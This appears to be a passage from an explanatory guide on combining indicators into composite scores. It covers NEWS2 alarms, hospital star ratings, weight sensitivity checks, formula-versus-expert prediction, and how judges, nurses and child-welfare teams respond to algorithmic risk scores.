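Experts still disagree about whether a single measurement scoring 3 should escalate a patient's care. For patients with a suspected infection, *Evaluating risk*, part of the sepsis guideline from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), calls for a high-priority review whenever one measurement scores 3. If the reviewer thinks the infection is the likely cause, a NICE flowchart raises the patient's risk by at least one level. NICE's *Rationale and impact* says the committee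 lacked evidence for this and relied on clinical expertise. It also notes that the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges does not support routinely escalating care because of a single 3.

Staff seem to consider individual measurements as well as the total. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* (Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues, 2024) examined 35,991 sets of evening, night and weekend observations from respiratory patients in Nottingham. When the total was 4, staff called for an urgent medical review in 4.7% of cases if one measurement scored 3, and in 0.7% if none did. At a total of 6, the figures were 5.8% and 4.2%, a gap that could be due to chance. These results don't prove that patients with one extreme value were sicker, since nurses following the red-score rule would produce the same pattern. Still, about 15% of urgent reviews were for patients whose totals were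 below 5.

Dropping the total score and keeping only the single-parameter alarms would not clearly be better. *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients* compared the two approaches for 1,586 emergency patients. The single-parameter system was more strongly associated with death and with critical care in the emergency department, while a NEWS2 total above 4 was more strongly associated with admission to intensive care. Both predicted all of these outcomes poorly when used as yes/no triggers.

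### Fragile composites in health care

Ratings of whole hospitals combine indicators that are much less closely related than pulse and temperature. *The problem with composite indicators* (Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos, 2018) lists six common faults in such composites.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Unclear methods | One US scheme counts operating profit margin as a measure of quality, with no clear reason |
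| Lopsided choice of measures | 15 of the 57 measures behind the US hospital star ratings concerned cardiovascular disease |
| Weak or missing data | The star ratings averaged whatever each hospital reported, and hospitals that reported on more areas did worse |
| Banding before combining | In a British stroke rating, a typical time to treatment just under 30 minutes scores 100 and one just over scores 90 |
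| Unjustified weights | A US safety index gave pressure ulcers 18 times the weight of hip fractures after surgery, because they are more common |
| No sign of uncertainty | In simulations, about 30% of US hospitals changed star rating from year to year by chance alone |

Several of these faults would also affect the nurse's tool. If nobody had recorded A's weight and the software averaged the other two ratings, A would score 50 instead of 40 and move ahead of B. Banding is the easiest fault to fix. Barclay and colleagues suggest drawing a straight line between the cut-off points, so that a stroke unit with a typical time of 37 minutes scores 93.

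In *Concordance of Hospital Ranks and Category Ratings Using the Current Technical Specification* (2022), Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos later measured how much such choices matter. The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, gives hospitals one to five stars to help patients choose. In the 2021 version, CMS converted 49 measures into z-scores, which show how far a hospital is from the average, and grouped them into five areas. Deaths, safety, readmissions and patient experience each had a weight of 0.22, and timely and effective care had 0.12. The researchers recalculated the stars of 3,339 hospitals with reasonable alternatives to the z-scores, the grouping and the weights, then ran 10,000 simulations that varied all three at once.

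| Change to the method | Hospitals with a different star rating | Average move in rank (percentile points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed standards for each measure instead of z-scores | 55.4% | 15.4 |
| Six statistically derived groups instead of five | 31.9% | 6.6 |
| Equal weights for the five areas | 24.5% | 2.6 |
| All three varied together (average of simulations) | 51.8% | 15.0 |

Scaling mattered more here than weights, which get most of the attention in debates about composites. One measure was the time patients spend in the emergency department. The average was 151 minutes, which is a z-score of 0. The alternative scale gave full marks below 120 minutes and almost none above 600, so 151 minutes scored 99 out of 100. The z-score shows how a hospital compares with others, while the alternative scale reflects whether the time is long enough to matter.

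In the equal-weights row, hospitals moved by fewer than three percentile points on average, yet a quarter of them changed stars because many were close to a boundary between star bands. Larger jumps were less common, and 79% of hospitals with four or five stars kept four or five in the simulations. Some of the movement in the first row is a general shift upwards, since the share of hospitals with one star fell from 9.6% to 4.4%. A patient could therefore reasonably prefer a five-star hospital to a two-star one but should give little weight to the difference between four stars and five.

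CMS has since added a rule similar to the NEWS2 alarm. Previously, a hospital in the worst quarter for safety could still earn five stars by doing well elsewhere. According to CMS's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026), such hospitals can now get at most four stars if they report at least three safety measures, and from 2027 they will lose a star instead. The cap affected 15 hospitals in 2026. Mondaq's *CMS updates pay price rules and adds new quality steps for 2026* reports that, on 2024 data, the cap would have changed the ratings of 14 of 2,847 hospitals, while deducting a star would have changed the ratings of 459. Both rules address the same concern, but the deduction affects about 30 times as many hospitals. By CMS's figures, about a quarter of rated hospitals report too few safety measures for either rule to apply.

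Few developers publish tests like Barclay and colleagues'. McDonnell, Dullat and colleagues (2026), in *Methods to derive composite indicators used for quality and safety measurement*, reviewed 390 publications on health-care composites, 325 of which built one. They scored each of the 325 from 0 to 2 on how fully it reported ten stages of development. Data analysis averaged 1.85 and the choice of indicators 1.54, but uncertainty analysis, which includes testing other weights and rules, averaged 0.74 and missing data 0.71. Only 64 of the 325 got the full 2 points for uncertainty analysis. The scores measure reporting, and some teams may have run tests they didn't report. But users can't rely on unpublished tests, and the papers that compared methods generally found that results varied considerably.

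### A check to run before using a score

A team can test its own composite in a spreadsheet with a week's real cases.

1. Write down the decision that the score will drive, such as which two patients get a visit this morning.
2. Ask frontline users which other weights, scale ends and rules they would find reasonable, and fix the list before calculating anything. Otherwise it is tempting to leave out the versions that upset the ranking.
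3. Recalculate the scores, first changing one thing at a time and then several together.
4. Count the cases that enter or leave the group that gets the action, and look at each of them.

In this invented caseload of six patients, the nurse has time for two visits. The baseline is the equal-weights average. The fourth version gives a nutrition score of 100 to any weight loss of 10% or more, instead of 20%.

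| Patient (falls, medication, nutrition) | Equal weights | Weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Weights 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | New nutrition scale | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (90, 10, 20) | 40 | 52 | 29 | 47 | 90 |
| B (40, 40, 40) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 53 | 40 |
| E (70, 60, 50) | 60 | 63 | 59 | 77 | 70 |
| F (20, 85, 25) | 43 | 41 | 54 | 52 | 85 |
| G (30, 20, 60) | 37 | 33 | 34 | 50 | 60 |
| H (10, 10, 10) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 13 | 10 |
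| Visits | E, F | E, A | E, F | E, B | A, F |

E gets a visit under every version except the last, which ignores that E has three serious problems. G and H never get one. The second visit goes to F, A or B depending on the formula, so for three of the six patients, getting a visit depends on choices the nurse would never see.

Large projects do this too. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which ranks countries, uses 47 sets of choices. These include five ways of rescaling the data, and equal and random weights as well as the official ones. Random weights are useful because nobody can pick them to get a particular result, but they should stay within a range that users would accept.

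Counting the cases that move is more informative than the correlation between the old and new rankings, which teams often report because it tends to look reassuring. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which ranks countries by how prepared they are for possible AI sentience, switched from an average to a geometric mean and found a rank correlation of 0.982. Italy still fell from 24th to 29th because it scored 5 on one category and 55 on another, and Patient A is the equivalent case in a nurse's caseload.

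If hardly any cases move, the exact weights matter little, and the team can pick the simplest version. If many move, the team has to justify its choice of weights to the people who will use the score, or stop using the score to separate cases that are so close together. In the caseload above, the software could put E at the top and G and H at the bottom, and show A, B and F as a group whose order depends on how much weight a fall gets relative to a missed tablet or a missed meal.

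## Deciding whether the tool or the user combines the indicators

In the caseload of six, the order of Patients A, B and F depended on how much a fall matters compared with a missed tablet or a missed meal. If the software doesn't set that order, the nurse has to do it at the start of her shift. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes these two approaches. In mechanical combination, a formula or fixed rule turns the information into a conclusion. In clinical combination, which later researchers often call holistic, a person thinks the case over, sometimes with colleagues.

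The dispute is only about how to combine information. As *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* points out, a formula can include an interviewer's subjective score, and experts still have to choose which information to use.

### The case for the tool

A nurse who can make only two visits has to choose which patients to see, so someone has to combine the indicators. If the screen shows no total, she combines them in her head, and nobody can inspect the weights she uses. This applies when patients compete for the same visits. If a pharmacist deals with medication errors, a dietitian with nutrition and a physiotherapist with falls, each can work down a separate list, and nobody has to weigh missed meals against falls.

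A formula also gives the same answer every time it receives the same ratings, whereas human raters add error, as *A meta-analytic perspective on the valid use of subjective human judgement* notes about medical school admissions. But a formula can be consistently wrong, as the algorithm that used cost in place of illness was. Its output also varies with its inputs, so if nurses judge the nutrition rating by eye, a formula won't remove the variation in their ratings. Cho (1992), in *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation*, had people evaluate six invented job offers twice, two weeks apart. They gave either one overall rating or separate ratings of up to twelve attributes, which a formula then combined. The scores changed less between sessions when people rated more attributes, but the correlation between sessions did not improve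 significantly, and Cho concluded that the order of preference might be no more consistent.

The strongest evidence for letting the tool combine the indicators concerns accuracy. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed early comparisons of formulas and experts in a 1954 book, and researchers have repeated the exercise since. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

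*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combines the results of 17 studies, with 25 separate samples, that compared a formula with experts in choosing employees and students. With one partial exception, the experts could see everything the formula used, and they often had more information. The table shows the average correlation between the prediction and the outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

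| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formula's correlation with job performance is more than 50% higher than the experts'. If predictions and performance both follow bell curves, the formula would rank the better of two random applicants first only 64.5% of the time, and the experts 59% of the time. The formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes under the strictest correction for formulas that fit chance patterns, and the experts' figure in the bottom row comes from only 161 students. But Kuncel and colleagues expect that the gap would widen if they had the data to correct for imprecise measures of performance and for the fact that employers see only the performance of people they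 hire.

A team doesn't need a large data set to build a useful formula. Rousson, Trächsel and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the cost of simplicity in score building*, used the answers of 233 young Swiss men to 20 yes/no questions about their drinking. Clinicians had interviewed the men and found that 78 had an alcohol use disorder. Some formulas gave each question its own fitted weight, and others gave one point for each "yes" on a selection of the questions. The fitted formulas reached an AUROC of 0.828 to 0.848, depending on the statistical method, and the simple sums reached 0.835 to 0.850.

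Those figures are corrected for overfitting, which happens when weights adapt to chance patterns in the sample, making a formula look better on the data used to fit it than on new people. Before correction, the fitted formula that used all 20 questions looked clearly better than the corresponding sum, by 0.890 to 0.864. The correction took 0.052 off the fitted formula and only 0.016 off the sum. However, all 20 questions were supposed to point towards the same diagnosis, which suits equal weights.

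In all these studies, the researchers could check the predictions against an outcome, such as a diagnosis or a supervisor's rating. The nurse's overall need score has no such outcome, because no later event can show how many missed meals are as bad as a fall. The evidence therefore supports using software to combine age, drugs and past falls into a fall rating. For combining the ratings for falls, medication and nutrition into one score, it supports only the claim that a formula will apply its weights consistently. A team could make the overall score checkable by having it predict one outcome, such as an unplanned hospital admission, but the score would then ignore any harm that doesn't lead to hospital.

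### Why people combine badly

People change how much weight they give each indicator from case to case, often without meaning to. Kuncel and colleagues explain this with the lens model, a way of studying judgment that goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. Researchers calculate the average weight an expert gave each indicator in past judgments, then apply those weights to every case. The resulting formula consistently predicts better than the expert.

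For example, an interviewer may give past achievements a lot of weight for one candidate and little for the next. In practice, most such adjustments are errors rather than real insight, and experts typically add very little or nothing to a well-weighted formula.

Combining indicators is hard even for someone who knows the right weights. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) asked people online to choose between phone plans for an imaginary customer and told them how much data the customer used. The plans had two, three or four attributes, drawn from the cost of the device, a monthly fee, a charge for data and a quarterly Wi-Fi fee. One plan was always cheaper overall, and participants could earn more by choosing it. Each person made 50 choices from a pool of 662 problems, and the researchers repeated ten problems to see whether the person chose the same plan again.

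They measured how strongly the attributes conflicted with a ratio:

ratio = |difference in overall value| / sum of the differences on each attribute

The numerator and denominator of the ratio both count each attribute at its proper weight, but the denominator ignores which option is ahead. The ratio is 1 when one option is at least as good on everything, and close to 0 when the advantages on each side nearly cancel out. People contradicted their earlier choice about 5% of the time when the ratio was close to 1, and more than four times as often when it was lowest. They were also slower, less sure and more often wrong when the ratio was low. These patterns held after the researchers controlled for the difference in cost between the plans, so they weren't just the result of some plans being almost equally good.

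The same calculation works for the nurse's patients. With weights of 0.5 for falls, 0.3 for medication and 0.2 for nutrition, E is rated higher than B on all three indicators, so the ratio is 1. After weighting, A is ahead of B by 25 points on falls and behind by 9 on medication and 4 on nutrition, so the ratio is (25 − 9 − 4)/(25 + 9 + 4) = 12/38, or about 0.32. With equal weights, the ratio for A and B is 0.

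The ratio depends on conflict between the figures, not their number, so a nurse can probably compare many pairs of patients using three ratings. She is likely to be least consistent on pairs like A and B, whose order also changes with a formula's weights. The phone-plan experiment is only a rough guide, because she has more experience than the participants had but no agreed exchange rate to work from.

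People also neglect a figure when they can't tell whether it is good or bad. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students what salary they would offer a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 KY programs. The other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Students who saw both candidates offered more to the one with 70 programs, though the difference was borderline significant. Among students who saw only one candidate, those who saw the one with better grades offered more. They knew what a grade average of 4.9 meant, but had little idea whether 10 programs was a lot.

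In another of Hsee's experiments, 202 students said how much they would pay for CD players. One player had less sound distortion (0.003% against 0.01%) and the other held more discs (20 against 5). Among students who saw only one player, those shown the 20-disc player would pay more. When Hsee told students that distortion ranged from 0.002% for the best players to 0.012% for the worst, they would pay more for the player with better sound, whether they saw one player or both. In Hsee (1998), people who saw only one set of dishes valued a set of 24 intact pieces above a set that had the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones.

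A nurse who opens one record at a time is like the students who saw one candidate. If the record shows "3 missed doses this month" beside "fell on Tuesday", she may go by the fall because she doesn't know whether three missed doses is unusual. A simple remedy is to show the usual range for each indicator, such as "most patients miss 0 to 2". Putting patients side by side also helps but doesn't guarantee a better decision. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that these experiments don't settle which way of judging is reliable.

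### The case for the user

Choosing weights means deciding what matters, and a software developer has no special authority to decide that. Software can also hide that a choice was made. Meyer warns that using an algorithm may imply that human biases no longer affect a decision.

This is a good argument against letting developers set the weights, but it doesn't follow that each nurse should set them for each patient. Her values have no more authority than the developer's, and the nurse on the next shift may have different ones. Who should set the weights depends on the decision. When patients compete for a limited number of visits, the agency has to set them, because each patient would favour the weights that put them first. When a decision affects only one person's care, such as whether to keep taking a sleeping tablet that makes falls more likely, the patient should set them. For bail, legislators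 and courts should set the weights, because they answer to the public for them.

A user may also know something that is missing from the data. For example, a scheduler may read in a discharge letter that the patient fell that morning. The experts in Kuncel and colleagues' studies often had extra information too, and they still did worse than the formulas. But much of that information was probably general impressions, while a fall that morning is a specific fact that should change the relevant rating.

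Users are poor judges of when to trust their own knowledge over the tool. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues, who found that people rely too much on an algorithm when their own insight is more valuable and too little when it is less valuable. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), Sele and Chugunova found that human monitors were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate. A designer therefore can't assume that the user will catch the tool's worst mistakes.

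It is better to let the nurse use private information to correct an indicator, and have the software recalculate the total. Suppose she finds a full pillbox in A's kitchen and changes A's medication rating from 10 to 70. With equal weights, A's total rises from 40 to 60, level with E, and A is still scored with the same weights as everyone else. This follows Kuncel and colleagues' observation that people are good at collecting information and worse at combining it. Correcting indicators doesn't work for facts that no indicator covers, such as a daughter's exhaustion, so the nurse also needs a way to override the order and record why.

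Cases also differ in which aim matters most. A fall is more dangerous for a patient who takes blood thinners, because a blow to the head may cause serious bleeding. If the team can state such a difference in advance, it can build the difference into the formula for all such patients. Otherwise, the lens-model research suggests that adjusting the weights case by case will mostly add error. But that research is about predicting outcomes and offers little evidence about what patients want. A dying patient who would rather risk a fall than stop walking has a reason that the agency can't anticipate when it sets the weights.

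A similar argument is that circumstances change and a formula can't adapt. Kuncel and colleagues reply that they know of no evidence of this in hiring, where what makes a good manager has stayed much the same for decades. They add that a weighted sum predicts well even when its weights are somewhat off, provided none of them should change sign. This is true on average, but individual cases close to a cut-off can still move, as the second visit did in the caseload of six. Their third reply, the most useful for designers, is that if an expert thinks the weights should change, the team can put the expert's new weights into the formula, which will still do better than the expert judging each case.

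### Letting users set the weights once

In *The effects of autonomy in mechanical prediction on perceived stakeholder perceptions*, Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2022) tested this compromise with 269 people who had hiring experience. Each predicted the job performance of 40 applicants from an intelligence test, a conscientiousness test and an interview rating.

| How people made the predictions | Average correlation with performance |
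|---|---|
| Judged each applicant in their head | 0.16 |
| Saw a formula's prediction and adjusted it | 0.28 |
| Chose percentage weights, which a formula applied | 0.31 |
| Had to use a prescribed formula | 0.36 |

People who chose their own weights did nearly twice as well as those who judged in their heads. This suggests that the second group did worse mostly because they applied weights inconsistently, and less because they had mistaken ideas about what matters. Choosing the weights or adjusting the prediction also made people feel more in control than using the prescribed formula did. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), a review of business forecasting, similarly reports that control over a model's settings can make users more satisfied and less inclined to alter its results afterwards. Users often avoid the worst model, even if they don't always pick the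 best one.

Better weights help little if the underlying ratings are poor. *AI-Based Thesis Assessment* (Gursahaney, Idrisov and colleagues, 2026) examines RubiSCoT, which uses a large language model to grade university theses. The system scores 35 criteria across five chapters and combines them using weights that its developers set from expert judgment and never checked against supervisors' priorities. The researchers asked 84 thesis supervisors to divide 100% among the criteria for each chapter, and their weights differed considerably from the defaults. For the introduction, the developers' weight for how well the student places the work in its academic field was 16 percentage points higher than the supervisors'.

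The researchers then regraded 80 theses with four new versions of the system that used the supervisors' weights. These ranged from one set of weights for everybody to separate sets for four types of degree. With the original weights, the system's chapter scores differed from the supervisors' scores by 11.18% on average. The best new version reduced the difference to 10.85%, a gain that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.458), and one version did slightly worse than the original. When two supervisors had graded the same thesis, their scores differed by 4.44%.

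Gursahaney and colleagues suggest that the system and the supervisors interpret the criteria and the evidence differently, a problem that no set of weights can correct. They also suggest that the system's scores may have varied too little across the criteria for weights to matter. If it gives a chapter 70, 72 and 74 on three criteria, every weighted average falls between 70 and 74. The supervisors in the survey also may not have graded the theses themselves, and people don't always grade by the weights they report. A team in this position should compare the tool's individual ratings with those of experienced users before negotiating weights.

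### A decision table

Four questions help a team choose between a composite, separate indicators and both.

1. Do people agree on the weights? They agree well enough if the weightings they find reasonable put the same cases at the top.
2. How long does the user have for each case? *Discretion in the Loop* cites Snyder and colleagues' finding that people rely more on algorithms when they must decide quickly, so a total that someone sees for ten seconds will often become the decision.
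3. How often does the user know something important that the data lack?
4. What does inconsistency cost? The cost is high for bail or benefits, where people in the same situation are entitled to the same treatment, and low if a nurse will see both patients by the afternoon anyway.

The recommendations below are inferences from the research above, and none of those experiments varied all four conditions.

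| Agreement on weights | Time per case | Private information | Cost of inconsistency | What to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Seconds | Rare | High | A composite, with an alarm for extreme single values |
| Good | Minutes | Common | High | Both, with a way to correct an indicator and recalculate |
| Poor, but an agency or court can settle it | Minutes | Any | High | Separate indicators until that body publishes its weights, then both |
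| Poor, because the choice belongs to the person affected | Long | Common | Low | Separate indicators, each with its usual range |
| Unnecessary, because a different service handles each problem | Any | Any | Any | Separate indicators, each sent to the service that handles it |

The nurse's agency fits the third row because its managers can settle the weights after consulting nurses and patients, and she has a few minutes for each patient. If the agency later hired a pharmacist to visit everyone with a high medication rating, no one would need to weigh F's 85 for medication errors against A's 90 for falls, and that part of the choice would fall under the last row.

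## How users respond to a single risk score

If the nurse's screen showed only a fall rating, she would probably get better at judging who is about to fall. She might also start to treat falls as more important than missed tablets or meals, although nobody at the agency had decided that they were. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, report that more than 100 civil rights and social justice organisations have similarly objected to risk tools in US courts, fearing that the emphasis on risk will lead judges to treat defendants more harshly.

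The objection is hard to test because a score can change a decision in two ways. Suppose a judge sees that a defendant has a 60% risk of a new arrest and detains him. The score may have raised her estimate of the risk, as intended. Or she may have already expected about 60%, and seeing the number may have led her to give the risk more weight relative to his job, his family and his right to prepare a defence. The court's records would be the same in both cases. Green and Chen cite an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk score made the judges more likely to imprison poorer defendants and less likely to imprison richer ones, but the experiment could not establish whether the score changed their estimates of the risk or the weight they gave it.

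### Separating a new estimate from a new priority

Green and Chen recruited 2,140 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small tasks. Some played a judge deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial, and others played an official deciding whether to approve a government loan for home improvements. A tutorial explained what they had to balance, such as the risk that a borrower would not repay and the aim of helping people on low incomes.

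Half of the participants in each setting saw the profile of a defendant or applicant and also a model's estimate of the risk, given in steps of ten percentage points with no advice on what to do. The other half saw only the profile. Within each half, a quarter estimated the risk for 40 profiles, and three-quarters made yes-or-no decisions on 30 without estimating the risk. Green and Chen separated the tasks because asking people to estimate risk would draw their attention to it. For each profile, they used the average estimate as a stand-in for the risk perceived by the deciders who saw the same information.

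They then fitted an equation to the decisions:

log-odds of detention or refusal = a + b·r + c·s + d·r·s

Log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of detention or refusal. The variable r is the estimated risk in steps of ten points, and s is 1 for people who saw the score and 0 for the rest. If the score affected decisions only by changing people's risk estimates, c and d would both be zero.

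| | Bail, no score | Bail, score | Loans, no score | Loans, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of risk | 40.6% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Quality of estimates (1 is best) | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Detained or refused | 44.5% | 42.1% | 22.1% | 23.1% |

The puzzle is clearest in the loan columns. People who saw the score were more accurate and thought the applicants much safer than people who did not see it, but they refused just as many.

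In the bail setting, people who saw the score detained fewer of the defendants whose risk they estimated at below about 42%, and more of those they placed above it. In the loan setting, people who saw the score were more cautious at every level of risk. An applicant with an estimated risk of 30% had an 8.7% chance of refusal without the score and an 18.8% chance with it.

Green and Chen ran simulations to isolate the effect of the change in priorities. If the score had only improved people's risk estimates, they would have refused 14.9% of the loans, down from 22.2% without a score. With the change in priorities included, they refused 23.2%. The paper reports the 8.3-point difference between 14.9% and 23.2% as the loss of aid. In the bail setting, the change in priorities lowered detention rates by 3.0 points for Black defendants and 4.9 points for white defendants, which widened the gap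 between them from 5.6 to 7.5 points. Someone who mainly wants fewer people in jail might still welcome the change.

The loan result depends heavily on using one group's risk estimates as a stand-in for another group's beliefs. People who estimated risks could earn a bonus for accuracy, which gave them a reason to move close to the model's figure, but people who decided on loans had no such reason. If the deciders paid the score little attention, their refusal rate would have stayed about the same, as it did, while the estimators' average fell by 14 points. The equation would then count the mismatch as extra caution. Green and Chen report that their data rule out the explanation that the score made people more confident, but their design makes inattention harder to exclude. Inattention is less of a problem for the bail result, because the score did change decisions there.

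Participants did not seem to notice any change in themselves. After the task, those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not. So designers can't rely on asking users whether a score has changed their priorities.

### When advice becomes a reference point

A recommendation could also distort decisions without changing the user's estimate or values, if the user fears going against advice and being wrong. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this mathematically, with a decision-maker who chooses between a safe action and a risky one and faces an extra personal penalty for a mistake that goes against the recommendation. The penalty could come from audits or public criticism. It could also come from loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain,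 if people compare their results with what would have happened had they followed the advice.

Suppose the nurse's safe action is to visit today and her risky action is to wait. A needless visit counts as a loss of 1, and a fall she could have prevented counts as a loss of 9. She should visit when the risk is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Now suppose her loss from a fall rises by 9, to 18, if the tool had recommended a visit, because her manager will ask why she didn't go. Her loss from a needless visit rises by 1, to 2, if the tool had recommended waiting.

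| Tool's advice | Risk above which the nurse visits |
|---|---|
| None | 1/(1 + 9) = 10% |
| Visit today | 1/(1 + 9 + 9) = 5% |
| Wait | (1 + 1)/(1 + 9 + 1) = 18% |

Whenever she estimates the risk at between 5% and 18%, after taking the tool's advice into account as evidence, she follows its recommendation. Within that range, what she learned in the patient's kitchen does not affect her decision, although the agency wanted her to use it.

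McLaughlin and Spiess suggest two remedies. If users are afraid to depart from one kind of recommendation, the tool should give that recommendation less often. The tool can also give no recommendation in borderline cases, which loses some information but leaves users free to act on what they know. Both remedies follow from the model's assumptions, and the researchers did not test them on people. The model assumes that the safe action always prevents the harm, but a visit would not always prevent falls in a patient like C, whose nerve disease causes them.

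The theory can apply to a bare score, because a user may read a high figure as advice to act. It also helps explain why people use scores selectively. Green and Chen point to evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges override recommendations to release people far more readily than recommendations to detain them, and the Utah judges who saw the Public Safety Assessment still set cash bail in most cases where it recommended release. A judge who releases someone against advice may face public anger after a new crime, but one who detains someone against advice rarely does, because nobody can show that the person would have stayed out of trouble. In the model's terms, the extra cost is large for overriding advice to detain and almost zero for overriding advice to release.

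### Teams that saw a score and did not simply follow it

Child-protection agencies in the United States have tested single risk scores with professionals making real decisions. *Better Together?* reports a trial in which the economists Grimon and Mills randomly chose the families for whom social workers could see a score. The trial ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Each weekday, teams of about five reviewed new reports of suspected abuse or neglect and chose about 30% of the families to investigate.

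One team member read the caller's allegation aloud. Another then looked up the score, from 1 to 20, and the team discussed the case until everyone agreed. The score predicted whether the county would place the child in foster care within two years. A model computed it from past records, mostly the family's earlier contact with child protection, and did not use the new allegation. The screen showed the highest score in the household most prominently, with each child's score beside it and a chart of the share of children removed from home at each score. That share was 14% at a score of 15 and 48% at 20. The teams seem to have discussed the score but never the percentages, even though a worker could easily take 15 out of 20 to mean a high probability of removal.

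When teams could see the score, children had 21% fewer later hospital admissions for injuries, or about 0.03 fewer per child from a base of 0.17 (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit that often go with abuse or neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). All six kinds were less common, though none of the individual differences was significant at the 5% level. The trial found no detectable change in later reports to the agency or in removals from home. Earlier versions of the paper also reported a highly significant narrowing of the gaps in harm between groups of children, but the February 2026 revision corrects a statistical error behind that result, and the narrowing could be due to chance.

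Showing teams the score did not change the total number of investigations, and the chance of an investigation barely varied with the score, whether or not the team could see it. The score therefore did not crowd out everything else, but it did change which families the teams chose to investigate. Among the children who were not investigated, those whose teams had seen the score suffered less harm afterwards, which suggests that these teams were better at recognising families they could safely leave alone. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% when they did not.

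Grimon and Mills explain this by what the score left out. State law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history, and forbids one if the allegation doesn't amount to abuse or neglect, however high the score. Teams also had to consider whether another visit would help. About 30% of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year. As with Patients C and D, a high risk does not mean that a visit will lower it. Teams may also have considered fairness. If the county had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, it would have investigated many more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did, without a larger reduction in harm for those groups.

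The legal limits are documented, but the other two explanations are inferred from the pattern of decisions. The teams' notes provide some more direct evidence. With the score available, teams were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new" or "prior". This fits the idea that the score saved them from piecing together the family's history and left more attention for the current situation. Word counts are weak evidence of what people valued, though, and Grimon and Mills also can't rule out that any number would have reminded teams to think about the family's past.

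### What caseworkers said about the scores in Douglas County

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams reviewed 207 reports of suspected maltreatment. The meetings were part of a larger randomized trial, so only some teams could see a score. The tool was similar to the one in Grimon and Mills's trial and also scored children from 1 to 20 by their risk of placement in foster care within two years.

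The screen showed the score on a dial, next to a chart of the predicted placement rate at each score. The rate was below 5% for scores under 9 and reached 35% at 20. Here too, the caseworkers discussed only the score. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and a team that was unsure about a complicated family found that an 8 matched its uncertainty and didn't help. Another caseworker called such scores useless. The teams had to either investigate or close the report, and a middle score favored neither choice. They could have agreed to investigate above a certain placement rate, but Eiermann and colleagues saw no team do this. The researchers suggest that caseworkers may have overlooked the chart, or that the rates in the middle were too close together to seem meaningful.

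Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has its own well-known screening tool, and one of the tool's stated aims is to make screeners' use of data more consistent (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). A score that teams take seriously only at the extremes will do little for consistency, because two teams are most likely to disagree about the unclear cases in the middle.

When a score matched the team's view, the caseworkers noted it and moved on. When it didn't, they looked for faults in the tool. They argued that it gave too much weight to old events or to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, or that it lacked context, such as the help a family was already getting. In one meeting, a caseworker guessed that a score would be 8. It was 15, but after a colleague confirmed that the family's history was "not too bad", the caseworker stuck with 8.

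Some of these criticisms were correct. The model did leave out the current allegation, so its scores could not reflect a fresh injury or a recent divorce. The same was true of the scores that agreed with the team, but Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question one of those. A low score for a family with no history shows little about a new allegation, so a team that has already decided to close the report has good reason not to treat the score as confirmation. Other criticisms were guesses. The caseworkers had three hours of training, some admitted that they hadn't read the materials, and they could not check whether alcohol had raised a score.

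Across the transcripts, the score had no detectable relationship with the decision to investigate (p = 0.72). Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed a decision. In one, a team had decided to close an ambiguous report of physical abuse but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to refer a report of sexual abuse to colleagues who were already dealing with the family. Both changes were towards more intervention, as the reference-point theory would predict if workers mainly fear ignoring a warning. In a separate discussion, caseworkers worried that a supervisor might overturn their decision to close a report because of the score. All three observations are consistent with that fear, but they are a small basis for a theory.

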